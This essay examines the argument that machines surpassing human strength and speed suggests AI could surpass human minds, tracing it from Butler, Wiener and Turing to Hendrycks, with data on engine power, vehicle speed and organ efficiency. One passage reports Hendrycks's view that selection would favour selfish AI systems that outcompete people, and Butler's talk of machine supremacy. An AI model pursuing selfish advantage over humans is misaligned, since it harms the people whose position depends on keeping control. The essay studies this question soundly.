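# Machines that surpassed the human body, and what they imply about AI surpassing the human mind

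## The argument and where it comes from

Machines do many physical things better than people. A car outpaces any runner, a crane lifts loads that no weightlifter could, and an aircraft flies, which the human body cannot do. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that if engineers could build machines that exceed the body, they can probably build machines that exceed the mind. Some add that this would be the latest case of machines surpassing human abilities, which has been happening since the steam engine.

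AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks from AI, opens its article *Human level is not the limit* with a short version of the argument. People have built skyscrapers far taller than themselves, bulldozers far stronger and airplanes far faster. Similarly, the article argues, there is good reason to expect that machines could one day far exceed people at general mental problem-solving. In another copy of the text, AISafety.info adds bridges, which are sturdier than people.

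The bulldozer and the airplane are better examples than the skyscraper because they do something that people also do (shift earth, cover distance), and do more of it. A skyscraper's size is a property rather than an activity, and hills are larger than people too, yet no one takes that as evidence about minds. From here on, *capacity* means something that a person or a machine can do to a measurable degree, such as lifting, running or multiplying.

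### The argument in steps

AISafety.info needs only two sentences for the thought. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Machines have exceeded human physical capacities.
2. They did not stop at the human level.
3. Intelligence is a capacity of the same kind: machines can have it, and there is room for more of it above the human level.
4. The record with physical capacities therefore supports the same expectation for intelligence.

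The remark about a familiar pattern is a separate claim, and it needs its own defence:

5. If AI surpassed people, that event would continue the old pattern.

Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims that anyone can check. Step 2 matters more than it may seem to. If steam engines had stopped improving once they were as strong as a good labourer, machines would still have matched the body, but they would be no reason to expect minds far beyond the human one.

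Most of the dispute concerns step 3, which combines several claims. A critic who thinks "intelligence" is a loose name for a set of unrelated skills will deny that it comes in amounts the way lifting power does. Another critic may accept that it comes in amounts but hold that brains do something no computer can do. A third could accept that intelligence comes in amounts and that computers can think, yet doubt that there is much room to improve on human intelligence, because many problems have a best answer and clever people already come close to it.

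Step 4 has a modest reading and an ambitious one. On the modest reading, the record only refutes the principle that makers cannot make anything better than themselves, and a single crane is enough to refute it. On the ambitious reading, the record is a basis for forecasting that machines will probably surpass human intelligence, since they surpassed human strength and speed. That forecast needs more than a list of cranes, cars and aircraft chosen because they succeeded. It also depends on which capacities machines have failed to exceed, and on how closely intelligence resembles the ones they did exceed. AISafety.info's wording, about what machines "can" eventually do, is closer to the modest reading.

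AISafety.info's comparison with bulldozers is closer to an illustration than to a premise, because the rest of the article's argument would stand without it. The article argues that evolution produces well-optimised systems but cannot plan ahead, and that it worked under constraints engineers do not share. Human heads, for example, have to fit through the birth canal. Humans were the first generally intelligent system that worked, and the article sees no reason to expect the first one to be close to the best. It then lists advantages that computers could have over brains.

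Evolution lends the comparison some support, because the same blind process produced both muscles and brains. If it left muscles far below what physics allows, it may have left brains far below that limit too. But it could also have come much closer to the limit with one organ than with another.

Claim 5 is independent of the rest. Someone could be certain that AI will surpass people and still think the event would be unlike anything that happened with engines. This matters because societies have long experience of living with machines that are stronger and faster than their owners. That experience is a fair guide to what comes next if the pattern continues. Otherwise, one could still learn from the history that AI will overtake people, but very little about what happens afterwards.

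### What it means to surpass someone

*Intelligence* here means the ability to reach goals by learning, reasoning and planning across many kinds of problems. This definition concerns what a system can do, and leaves open whether the system is conscious or works anything like a brain.

*Superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all mental tasks of interest. A pocket calculator beats every human at long multiplication, but it is not superintelligent because that is only one task. A system that could do any office job only about as well as an average employee would not qualify either, even if it disrupted the labour market. AISafety.info uses the word slightly more loosely, for a system that would hugely outperform people in many important domains, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The site adds that such a system would not be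 infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem.

"Surpass" is more ambiguous than either of these. A car easily surpasses a runner on *peak performance*, meaning the best result achieved on one measure, regardless of the resources used or how narrow the conditions are. Usain Bolt ran his world record 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, an average of just under 38 kilometres an hour. An ordinary family car can hold three times that speed for hours on a motorway.

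*Efficiency* is the result achieved per unit of energy, mass or money, and whether machines surpass the body in it depends on how one counts. A 70-kilogram runner uses very roughly 70 kilocalories, or about 0.3 megajoules, per kilometre. A car that burns six litres of petrol per 100 kilometres uses nearly 2 megajoules per kilometre, more than six times as much. With five people in the car, that falls to nearly 0.4 megajoules per person, which is close to the runner's figure.

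The runner does much better than the car on *versatility*, the range of conditions and tasks over which a performance holds up. He can leave the road, cross a stream, climb a flight of stairs and then sit down and peel an orange. The car needs a road or something like one. The runner is also far ahead on *self-sufficiency*, which is how far a body or machine fuels, repairs, steers and reproduces itself without outside help. He can digest many kinds of food, heal his own blisters and have children. The car depends on an oil refinery, a garage and a factory, and most cars still need a human to steer them.

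So "cars have surpassed runners" is true on one measure, false on two others and arguable on the fourth. This exposes a gap in the usual version of the argument. Bulldozers and airplanes show peak performance, but superintelligence by definition also requires versatility, because the system has to excel at nearly everything. No machine so far has exceeded the human body at nearly everything a body does. The argument therefore moves from narrow superiority to broad superiority, and a defender has to explain why broad superiority would be easier to achieve in intelligence than it has been in physical abilities.

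### Butler's machines

The comparison predates the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve back to the industrial towns of nineteenth-century Britain. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator describes Manchester and calls machines making machines the "mystery of mysteries". Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species* fifteen years later, and Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, read it soon after emigrating to New Zealand.

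Butler put the two ideas together in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press that he signed "Cellarius". He begins with the lever and the pulley, jumps to the engines of the giant steamship Great Eastern, and marvels at how much faster machines have developed than animals and plants. He asks where this will end, and answers that people are creating their "own successors". Every year, he writes, they give machines more power and more of the self-regulating, self-acting mechanisms that will one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

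That is an early form of step 3, with the governor on a steam engine as the primitive mind. Butler extrapolates from a trend, whereas the modern evidence comes from contests that machines won against people.

Butler also saw that machines were not self-sufficient, since they depended on people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. In his letter to The Press, he therefore predicts that they will treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, and that people may well be better off for it. But he then declares that the supremacy of the machines is only a matter of time and that humanity should destroy every one of them at once. If that is no longer possible, he says, humanity's servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, because a few lines earlier he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines.

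He had first seen machines as humanity's successors, but his view changed twice in the next nine years. According to Taylor and Dorin, a second letter, from 1865, describes machines as extensions of the human body that strengthen the species using them. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that machines were evolving as parasites on their makers and that human bodies would degenerate from lack of use. George Eliot took up some of these themes in 1879 and added mass unemployment.

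### Wiener and the price of a brain

The mathematician Norbert Wiener took up unemployment in *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He names Butler and says the automatic factory turns Butler's fantasy into an immediate and literal problem. He argues that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, because no American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new revolution, he says, would devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

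Some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first industrial revolution, and Wiener thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second, but he worried about everyone else. Once the second revolution was complete, he argued, a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anybody would pay for. He held that machines had the economic properties of slave labour, and that anyone who competed with slave labour accepted its conditions.

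Wiener's claim is about cost efficiency. His argument does not require a machine that outthinks the best human at anything. A machine that made routine decisions slightly worse than a clerk, at a hundredth of the clerk's wage, would do all the damage he describes. He accepts something like claim 5, since he presents the second revolution as a repetition of the first, but he takes no comfort from it. He draws the political conclusion that society would have to rest on values other than buying and selling. He tried to warn American trade union leaders, who listened sympathetically but took the matter no further.

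### Turing's aeroplane

In 1947 Wiener visited England and discussed his ideas with the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator types questions to an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Because both reply only in type, the machine's appearance doesn't count against it. Turing adds that no one wishes "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane" either.

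The sentence comes close to the modern comparison, but its purpose is almost the reverse. Turing wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities so that he could leave the physical ones out, and he draws no inference from one kind to the other. An aeroplane's speed is irrelevant to whether a man can think, just as a computer's failure in a beauty contest is irrelevant to whether a computer can.

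Turing did hope that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field, but on different grounds. He argued that a single digital computer with enough storage can imitate any other machine of its general type, and that a programmer might start with something like a child's mind and educate it. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

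More surprisingly, Turing thought that the record of past machines counted against him in the public mind. He observed that people see thousands of machines in their lifetimes. The machines are ugly, and each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, so people conclude that machines must be like that. Turing replied that human works and customs are a poor basis for generalising without a very large sample. As an example, he said that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

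The statistician I. J. Good, best known for his later argument about machines that design better machines, recalled the same scepticism. Good (1962) wrote that most scientists at the time of Turing's paper relied on "primitive scientific induction" and denied that anyone could build an intelligent machine. So around 1950 the standard lesson from the history of machines was the opposite of the one that AISafety.info draws. The lessons differ because the sceptics looked at how versatile machines had been, which was hardly at all, while the modern comparison looks at how strong and fast they became. Turing's warning about small samples applies to both arguments.

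### Bicycles at the Olympics

By 1960, resistance to the idea of intelligent machines had become a subject in itself. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote the paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" that September, and the magazine *Datamation* printed it in March 1963. Armer suggested treating intelligence as a continuum instead of asking whether a machine has it. That makes intelligence much easier to compare with strength and speed, since a machine can then have more or less of it and can overtake humans.

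A US National Security Agency report written in about 1964 lists Armer's paper in its bibliography and makes the sporting comparison explicitly. In a passage reproduced by the bookseller J. F. Ptak (2011), the report points out that Olympic footraces exclude bicycles, and that if bicycles were allowed, "a cyclist would be world champion". It adds that when chess bodies amend their rules to forbid mechanical aids, it will be a sign that computer researchers are nearing one of their goals.

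Unlike Butler's prophecy or Wiener's warning, the argument proposes a way to recognise that a machine has surpassed people, which is that the organisers of a contest ban it. Chess organisers do now forbid players to consult a computer. The bicycle is an odd example, though, because it does nothing without a cyclist, who supplies all the power and steering and would take the medal.

### Hendrycks and the steam drill

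Among these writers, Hendrycks (2023) makes the most direct and most recent use of the comparison. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* retells the American legend of John Henry, a railway worker who raced a steam-powered drill into a mountainside, beat it, and died from the effort. Hendrycks writes that people have felt anxious about superior machines since the age of steam, but that until quite recently machines were superior only in physical attributes such as speed and endurance. Machines are now much stronger than any human with a drill, and Hendrycks argues that "in the same way" people will one day be unable to compete in cognitive domains.

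That is the ambitious reading of step 4, stated as an unhedged prediction. A folk tale is weak support for it, and Hendrycks does not rely heavily on the tale. Between the two mentions of John Henry he gives separate reasons, most of them about the speed of computer hardware and the ease of copying software. Unlike a list of bulldozers and airplanes, the legend shows a time when a strong man could still win, and a spectator who judged from that one race would have been wrong about the future of drilling.

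Hendrycks uses the comparison as a premise in a larger argument. He holds that AI systems will vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread, so natural selection will act on them and tend to favour selfish ones. This would endanger people only if the systems could also outcompete them, and he uses the example of the steam drill to argue that they could.

Hendrycks accepts the parallel with physical machines for the question of who will win, but not for the consequences. He points out that humans are weaker than many other animals and dominate the planet because of their cognitive abilities. The survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on human decisions. If he is right, falling behind steam drills in strength didn't threaten people's position because that position never depended on strength, but falling behind in intelligence could.

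## How machines came to exceed human strength and speed

The claim that machines have exceeded human physical capacities is easiest to test by comparing peak performance, leaving aside cost and versatility. Power and speed both have long historical records. Machines now far exceed the human body in both, but they took much longer to do so than the usual account suggests, and for most of that time they did little of the world's work.

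### Power since Roman times

Power is the rate of doing work, and one watt is one joule per second. Most of the figures here come from Vaclav Smil, a scientist at the University of Manitoba who has written several histories of energy. *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels* (Smil, 2017) puts the useful power that most adult men can sustain at 75 to 120 watts. The range goes back to the French physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who studied men at work in 1798. A climb of nearly 3,000 metres up Tenerife in just under eight hours came to about 75 watts. Men who carried 68-kilogram loads of wood up 12 metres, 66 times a day, managed about 120 watts. This section uses a round 100 watts as the human figure.

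The engineer James Watt set one horsepower at 746 watts. According to *Wood to Coal*, he created the unit to help customers judge his steam engines. Real horses produced 500 to 850 watts, according to a review of Smil's *Energy and Civilization* on the blog Strata of the World (2018).

*World History and Energy* (Smil, 2004) lists the most powerful machines of each age from antiquity to the steam turbine, and *Energy Transitions* (Smil, 2017) ends the series with a slightly larger turbine. *The Energy Laboratory Newsletter*, from the University of Houston, lists 12 horsepower for an early steam engine of the kind that the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712.

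| Date | Source of power | Power | Multiple of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Person working steadily | 100 W | 1 |
| Roman era | Largest waterwheels | 2 kW | 20 |
| Middle Ages | Small wooden waterwheel | 80 W | 0.8 |
| 18th century | Good horse | 700 W | 7 |
| Early 18th century | Early steam engine | 9 kW | 90 |
| Late 18th century | Watt's engines, average | 20 kW | 200 |
| 1800 | Watt's engines, largest | 100 kW | 1,000 |
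| About 1900 | Largest turbines | 10 MW | 100,000 |
| Early 21st century | Largest steam turbine | 1.75 GW | 17.5 million |

These multiples depend on the figure used for human power. The Houston newsletter rates a labourer "working all day" at only 0.05 horsepower, or 37 watts. At that rate, the early steam engine would equal 240 labourers instead of 90. The difference matters for the smaller entries but hardly at all for the turbine.

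Long before the age of steam, the best Roman waterwheels did the work of twenty men. At Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, Roman builders installed sixteen wheels on one slope. One modern writer calculated that they ground enough flour for 80,000 people, but Smil thinks this figure rests on unrealistic assumptions about the water supply and arrives at about 11,000.

Then the peak barely rose for sixteen centuries. On Smil's figures, it was about 5 kilowatts around the year 1000 and no more than 8 in 1700, so Newcomen's engine was roughly level with the best waterwheels of its day. The peak then rose more than tenfold in the eighteenth century, a hundredfold in the nineteenth, and more than a hundredfold in the twentieth. Over 99 percent of the total increase, measured in watts, came after 1900. As step 2 of the argument says, machines did not stop at the human level, but they stayed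 within a factor of a hundred of it for a very long time.

### Levers and engines

Power is a better measure of strength than weight lifted, because a simple machine can multiply force without adding any work. Smil describes a set of pulleys that lets one labourer raise a 200-kilogram stone by pulling only as hard as he would to hold up 25 kilograms. But he must haul in 80 metres of rope to raise the stone 10 metres.

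Work is force multiplied by distance, so pulling with an eighth of the force over eight times the distance takes the same work, about 19,600 joules ignoring friction. A man working at 100 watts would need a little over three minutes to lift the stone, and he would need just as long without the pulleys if he were strong enough to lift it directly. An average Watt engine could lift it in one second.

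Levers, ramps, screws and winches all follow this rule. Most increase force and reduce distance, though a scythe or a catapult arm increases speed and reduces force. The person pulling or pushing still supplies the energy, as a cyclist does when riding faster than an Olympic runner.

A crane can lift far more than a weightlifter even when people supply all its power. Men walking inside a large wheel powered Roman cranes that raised up to 6 tonnes. In 1832, the French architect Auguste de Montferrand used pulleys and capstans (upright winches) to raise a 604-tonne granite column in Saint Petersburg. About 1,700 soldiers hauled it up in 105 minutes.

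An engine replaces human effort, whereas a lever only redirects it. Samuel Butler's letter did not distinguish between the two, but only the engine makes the comparison with minds interesting. A history of levers would give reason to expect tools that help people think, but no reason to expect machines that do the thinking themselves.

### Why engines could outgrow bodies

Muscles turn at most 20 to 25 percent of the energy in food into motion. A bigger body helps less than its size suggests, because an animal's resting energy use rises roughly with its mass to the power of 0.75. An animal ten times as heavy uses only about 5.6 times as much energy at rest.

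People can also combine their efforts. Smil estimates that 20 to 100 adults working together could sustain between 1.5 and 8 kilowatts. But only a limited number of people can grip a heavy object at once, and everyone in the group needs food.

A waterwheel needs no food, and its power depends on the stream. For a wheel that dips its paddles into a current, the power available is

½ × density of water × area of the paddle × (speed of the water)³.

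Power rises with the cube of the water's speed because the energy in each litre rises with the square of the speed, and faster water also brings more litres each second. A current of 1.5 metres per second carries just over 400 watts to a paddle 50 centimetres square. A crude medieval wheel captured about a fifth of that, which is why the table includes a machine weaker than a man. The same wheel in a current twice as fast would have had eight times the power.

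Water wheels filled from above use the water's weight instead. The available power is the mass of water arriving each second, times gravity, times the height of the fall. With 400 kilograms of water a second and a drop of 3 metres, that is nearly 12 kilowatts. A heavy wooden wheel would deliver less than 4 kilowatts of this, and a good nineteenth-century metal wheel more than 9. Builders could keep making such wheels larger as long as they had enough water. The largest, the Lady Isabella on the Isle of Man, was almost 22 metres across and delivered about 200 kilowatts in normal use from 1854.

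Steam engines made it possible to power machines without a river. Matt Ridley points out in *How Innovation Works* that before 1700, people burned wood and coal for heat and relied mainly on muscle for movement, and the two kinds of energy were separate. Newcomen's engine used heat to produce movement. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the steam so that it condensed and left a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston in. People could then get more power by burning more coal in a larger engine.

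Even so, the human body limited some machines. A steam locomotive of 1900 developed about 1 megawatt, and Smil (2017) explains in *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* that a man shovelling coal by hand could not fuel a more powerful one.

Fast vehicles also needed engines that were light for their power, because a vehicle has to carry its own engine. Smil gives a figure of about 1,000 grams per watt for both people and horses. A gas engine that the German engineer Nikolaus Otto was selling in 1874 weighed about 900 grams per watt, so it was about as powerful for its weight as a person. His next design, in 1876, weighed 250 grams per watt. By 1900 the petrol engine of a Mercedes weighed less than 9, and modern car engines weigh about 1.

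### Speed

Usain Bolt's average speed over his record 100 metres includes the standing start, so his top speed in that race, about 44.7 kilometres an hour, is fairer to compare with the top speeds of machines.

| Date | Runner or machine | Top speed | Multiple of Bolt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Usain Bolt | 44.7 km/h | 1 |
| 2008 | Fastest racehorse on record | 71 km/h | 1.6 |
| 1829 | *Rocket*, winner of the Rainhill locomotive trials | about 48 km/h | 1.1 |
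| 1899 | First car past 100 km/h, Camille Jenatzy's electric *La Jamais Contente* | 106 km/h | 2.4 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71, the fastest jet aircraft | 3,530 km/h | 79 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 39,897 km/h | about 890 |

None of these machines runs on legs; running robots came much later. The *Rocket*, which the engineers George and Robert Stephenson entered in a contest near Liverpool, was barely faster than today's best sprinter, and a good racehorse would have beaten it over a short distance, but it could keep going. Usain Bolt held his top speed for a couple of seconds, and the best marathon runners manage about 21 kilometres an hour for two hours. Horse-drawn coaches had averaged less than 10 kilometres an hour for centuries, and by 1900 trains easily went ten times as fast.

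Machines exceed human speed by much smaller multiples than they exceed human power, in large part because of air resistance. The power needed to push a vehicle through air rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so where air resistance is the main obstacle, eight times the power only doubles the speed. A Boeing 747 has about 120 times the power of that locomotive of 1900 but goes only nine times as fast, even with the help of the thin air at its cruising height of 11 kilometres. Apollo 10 reached its top speed above almost all of the atmosphere, with its engine off and the Earth's gravity pulling it in. Top speeds have largely levelled off since the 1960s.

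### Muscle did most of the work

The tables record only the best machines of each period, so they show little about what most people used. Smil estimates that waterwheels in the Roman Empire supplied less than 1 percent as much useful mechanical energy as people and working animals did, even on generous assumptions about the number of wheels. People continued to do such work themselves for many centuries after there was a machine that could do the work of twenty men.

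Smil writes that muscle remained the most important source of mechanical power for most of humanity until the middle of the twentieth century. Human muscle supplied more of that power than one might guess. Strata of the World highlights a surprising fact from Smil's book, that animals never supplied even 20 percent of it, although an ox or a horse is several times as strong as a person.

Steam was slow to replace muscle and water power. Newcomen's engines wasted so much fuel that they paid only at coal mines, where owners used them mostly to pump out water. In the United States around 1850, steam engines had almost twice the capacity of waterwheels, but waterwheels did more than twice as much work. Steam engines did not overtake them in work done until the late 1860s. Early industry even increased the demand for human labour. The workers who made parts for George Stephenson's first steam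 locomotive powered their lathe by turning a large wheel by hand, and they had to rest every five minutes.

Machines took even longer to replace horses. The engine in Karl Benz's three-wheeled carriage of 1885 delivered 500 watts, less than a good horse. In 1900 a farmer on the American Great Plains still ploughed with a team of six horses, which delivered at most 5 kilowatts, while his great-grandson's tractor has more than 250. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*, about a fifth of all farmland in the United States was used to feed working animals in 1910.

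A machine may exceed the human body's peak performance for centuries before it does most of the work, and new kinds of engine have often started out weaker than the animals they later replaced.

### A horse against the Tom Thumb

Around 1830 some railway builders were unsure whether to use steam. The *Cycloped*, a losing entry at the Rainhill trials, was powered by a horse on a treadmill. A similar machine in South Carolina, the *Flying Dutchman*, did better. It carried twelve passengers at about 19 kilometres an hour in 1830, but a steam locomotive replaced it before the end of the year.

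The best-known contest took place near Baltimore. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad opened in May 1830 with horses pulling its cars, as Klein (2019) recounts in *When a Horse Raced Against a Locomotive During the Industrial Revolution*. The inventor Peter Cooper had built the *Tom Thumb*, a small locomotive of about 1.4 horsepower, to convince the railroad's owners that steam would work.

John Latrobe, the railroad's lawyer, told the story in an 1868 lecture. In his account, which appears in *First American Steam Railroad (1830)*, the engine reached 18 miles (29 kilometres) an hour on a trial trip, and some excited passengers wrote whole sentences in notebooks to prove that it was possible at such a speed. On the way back, the engine met a grey horse that a stagecoach firm had harnessed to a car on the second track, and the two raced for home from an even start. The engine was ahead when a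 belt slipped off the drum that drove its blower. Without the blower, the fire burned less fiercely, the steam pressure fell, and the horse won.

This account may not be reliable. Latrobe was present that day, according to EyeWitness to History, but he described it 38 years later. The historian Charles Francis Adams dated the race to 28 August 1830 in an 1878 book, which Farm Collector's *Grey Horse vs Iron Horse* quotes, but he wrote it ten years after Latrobe's lecture and may have relied on it.

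A second recollection comes from a railroad director's daughter, who was on the trip and remembered sparks from the smokestack ruining the passengers' clothes and umbrellas. She too said that the horse won because a belt slipped, but she named a different owner, a Mr. Jenifer, and said the horse ran on the turnpike instead of the rails. Historic Homes Howard County's *Tom Thumb steam engine vs a horse* (2017) compares the two versions and leaves open whether the race happened. Some such race likely took place, because both accounts include the slipped belt, but the details are uncertain.

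If Latrobe was right, the engine was already the faster of the two and lost because it broke down. Engineers could work on reliability. The railroad chose steam despite the defeat and held trials for a working locomotive the following year.

### What people paid to improve

Much of the timing depended on cost. Smil argues that cheap slave labour limited the spread of waterwheels in the Roman world. In New England in the mid-1850s, steam power still cost about three times as much as water power, so mill owners had good reason to keep using water. By 1880, larger coal mines and better engines had made steam cheaper almost everywhere in the United States, and the mills switched to it.

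Improving power and speed was exceptionally profitable, which makes them favourable cases for the argument. Still, they represent more than two abilities, because pumping, hauling, digging and lifting all depend on power. The record supports a narrower version of step 1, that machines eventually exceeded people on most single measures that someone paid to improve. It does not show that machines have always been ahead, or that they overtook the body as a whole.

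## What bodies still do better than machines

Machines look best on measures of peak performance, such as power and top speed. The body does much better on efficiency, versatility and self-sufficiency. How much better depends on what one counts, even when comparing one machine with one organ.

### Kidneys, leaves and their replacements

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who founded a nonprofit for AI safety research, made a rough comparison between human inventions and the evolved organs that do similar jobs. He concluded that the inventions typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to reach the same level of performance. Manufacturing costs widen the gap by a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

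Paul Christiano's notes are informal, unsigned and undated. Scott Alexander (2022) reproduced part of them in *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about AI forecasts. *Paul Christiano*, a page in an online index to the blog, preserves the caption that names him as the author. The notes cite an article from August 2018 and contributed to a forecast from July 2020, so he probably wrote them between those dates.

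| Invention | Natural counterpart | What Christiano counted | His estimate for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Time to repay its energy cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that makes and liquefies gas | Liver storing fat | Time to repay its energy cost | 100 times worse |
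| V100 computer chip | Brain | Calculations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Christiano's comparison of a dialysis machine with kidneys shows how he arrived at such numbers. The machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about 10 hours a week, which he averages to 170 watts, about twice what the whole human body uses. He did not know how much energy a kidney uses, so he guessed half a watt because kidneys make up about half a percent of the body's mass. On those figures the machine uses 340 times as much energy, which he gives as two to three orders of magnitude in his text and rounds up to three in his table.

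The guess about the kidneys' energy use is probably much too low. Kidneys use a lot of energy for their size, usually given in physiology textbooks as 7 to 10 percent of the body's resting energy use, or about 6 to 8 watts. The dialysis machine would then use only 20 to 30 times as much energy as the kidneys. But it also does less, because it filters the blood for only a few hours a week and makes none of the kidneys' hormones.

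For manufacturing costs, Christiano assumed that a $15,000 dialysis machine serves 15 patients, or $1,000 per patient. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys 20,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. A 150-gram kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours of food energy, which is 100,000 times less. He thought the true ratio was closer to 10,000, because the dialysis industry has a reputation for waste.

Solar panels convert a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than leaves do, which makes them the better choice for a small roof, but plants are far better at using the energy they collect to make more of themselves. A large solar installation costs about $1 per watt. If its electricity is worth 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it needs 20,000 hours of full sun to earn that back, or about eleven years at five such hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double their mass in about half a day.

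Christiano acknowledges that his comparison is rough. He did not choose a representative sample, and he says he has little confidence in his estimates of manufacturing costs. One of them implies that a leaf captures as much energy as it took to make in about a minute, which is hundreds of times faster than any plant grows. Converting prices into energy also favours the body, because a machine's price includes wages and profits, while he counts only energy for the organ. He thinks this could exaggerate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

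The list leaves out some of the body's most impressive work. Christiano points out that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody tries to build it. He also doubts that anyone understands many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them.

The table has other problems that he doesn't mention. The row for locomotion is based on no calculation, only a few notes about drones and robot arms. One robot arm weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs about 4 and lifts 20. He also assumes that a sixty-cell solar panel covers ten square metres, when it covers about one and a half, so the weight advantage of leaves over panels is several times larger than the factor of 50 he gives. The table is good evidence that evolved organs are often much cheaper to build and run, but it isn't good evidence for any particular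 number.

### A newer chip against the brain

The computing entry is out of date. Christiano assumed that the brain does 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 20 watts, and that the V100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, does 50 trillion on 300 watts. Those figures make the brain 300 times as efficient. He then reduced the gap to a factor of about 30, partly because the chip calculates with more precision than a brain probably needs, and partly because 1,000 trillion was a high estimate for the brain.

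His figure for the V100 was 40 percent of the 125 trillion calculations a second that Nvidia advertised. Nvidia rates its B200, announced in 2024, at about 2,250 trillion at the same precision, using 1,000 watts. At 40 percent of that rating, the B200 would do 900 trillion calculations a second, or 0.9 trillion per watt, compared with 0.17 trillion for the V100. This reduces the brain's lead from 300 times to about 55 times, or from 30 times to about 6 times after Christiano's corrections.

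Uncertainty about the brain affects the efficiency comparison far more than the choice of chip does. According to Alexander, the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain does the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The B200 is already almost twice as efficient as a brain if the low figure is right, but the brain is more than 5,000 times as efficient as the B200 if the high one is. The brain's low power use could be an obstacle to AI, but nobody can say with much confidence how large its advantage is.

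Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used comparisons like these to forecast AI in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She assumed that an AI capable of transforming the economy would need about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. According to Alexander, she based that factor of ten partly on how evolved systems compare with designed ones. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) praises much of the report but says its central forecast, AI in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The factor of ten could still be right, because the forecast depended on many other assumptions.

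Comparing machines with kidneys and leaves can help predict the efficiency of artificial minds only if human engineering trails evolution by a similar amount in every field. Christiano thought the gap was surprisingly consistent. But his table includes a device that is ten times better than a leaf on one measure and 10,000 times worse on another, so the consistency depends on which measures are chosen. A better test would repeat the comparison with machines from 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap was similar across fields at each date.

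### Why animals outran robots in 2024

Legged robots allow a closer comparison with the body than cars do, because they move in the same way. *Why animals can outrun robots*, a 2024 review in Science Robotics by Burden, Libby and colleagues, starts from the observation that animals are better runners. It compares the two on range (how far a runner can go on its own), agility (which includes speed, jumping and turning) and robustness (how well it copes with damage or a change of terrain), and animals do better on all three.

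To test whether animals run better than machines because they have better parts, the review divided runners into five subsystems and compared them one at a time.

| Subsystem | Where engineering was ahead | Where animals were ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and petrol tanks refill about ten times as fast as animals digest food | Fat supplies over twice as much useful energy per kilogram as petrol, and 50 times as much as batteries |
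| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density, and about 10 times as strong | Some bone is remarkably good at stopping cracks |
| Muscles and motors | Motors reach at least 10 times the power of muscle per kilogram, and their efficiency can exceed 90 percent, against about 30 for muscle fibre | Muscle has 2 to 5 times the turning force of a motor without gears |
| Sensing | Strain gauges detect much smaller deformations than the body can | People have about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, while robots generally have a handful of sensors |
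| Control | Signals travel through a network cable with less than a thousandth of the delay in nerves | Brains have far more neurons and connections than comparable artificial networks |

With a few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better. Some of the exceptions matter. The energy in fat helps explain why animals have more range, and motors need gears, which add weight, to match the turning force of muscles. Still, the researchers did not think the parts could account for most of the difference between animals and robots. They imagined a cyborg with the best parts of each, including carbon-fibre bones, real muscles, body fat for fuel and fast electronic nerves. They suspected that even a computer simulation of this runner, with unbreakable limbs and almost unlimited computing power, would be less agile and robust than a real animal.

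If the parts are good enough, the remaining problem must be combining and controlling them, which the review calls integration. Improving one part can make another worse. A stronger motor, for example, may be too heavy for the leg that carries it. Parts can also behave unexpectedly once connected, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Engineers also lacked good measures of agility and robustness to aim for.

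This conclusion rests on a process of elimination and a thought experiment, because nobody has built the cyborg. The researchers also chose representative parts instead of averaging all the available data, since they found no principled way to weight such different animals and machines. But they had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and they expected legged robots to outrun animals one day. Animals have had at least a thousand times as many generations to improve, but robots are improving much faster.

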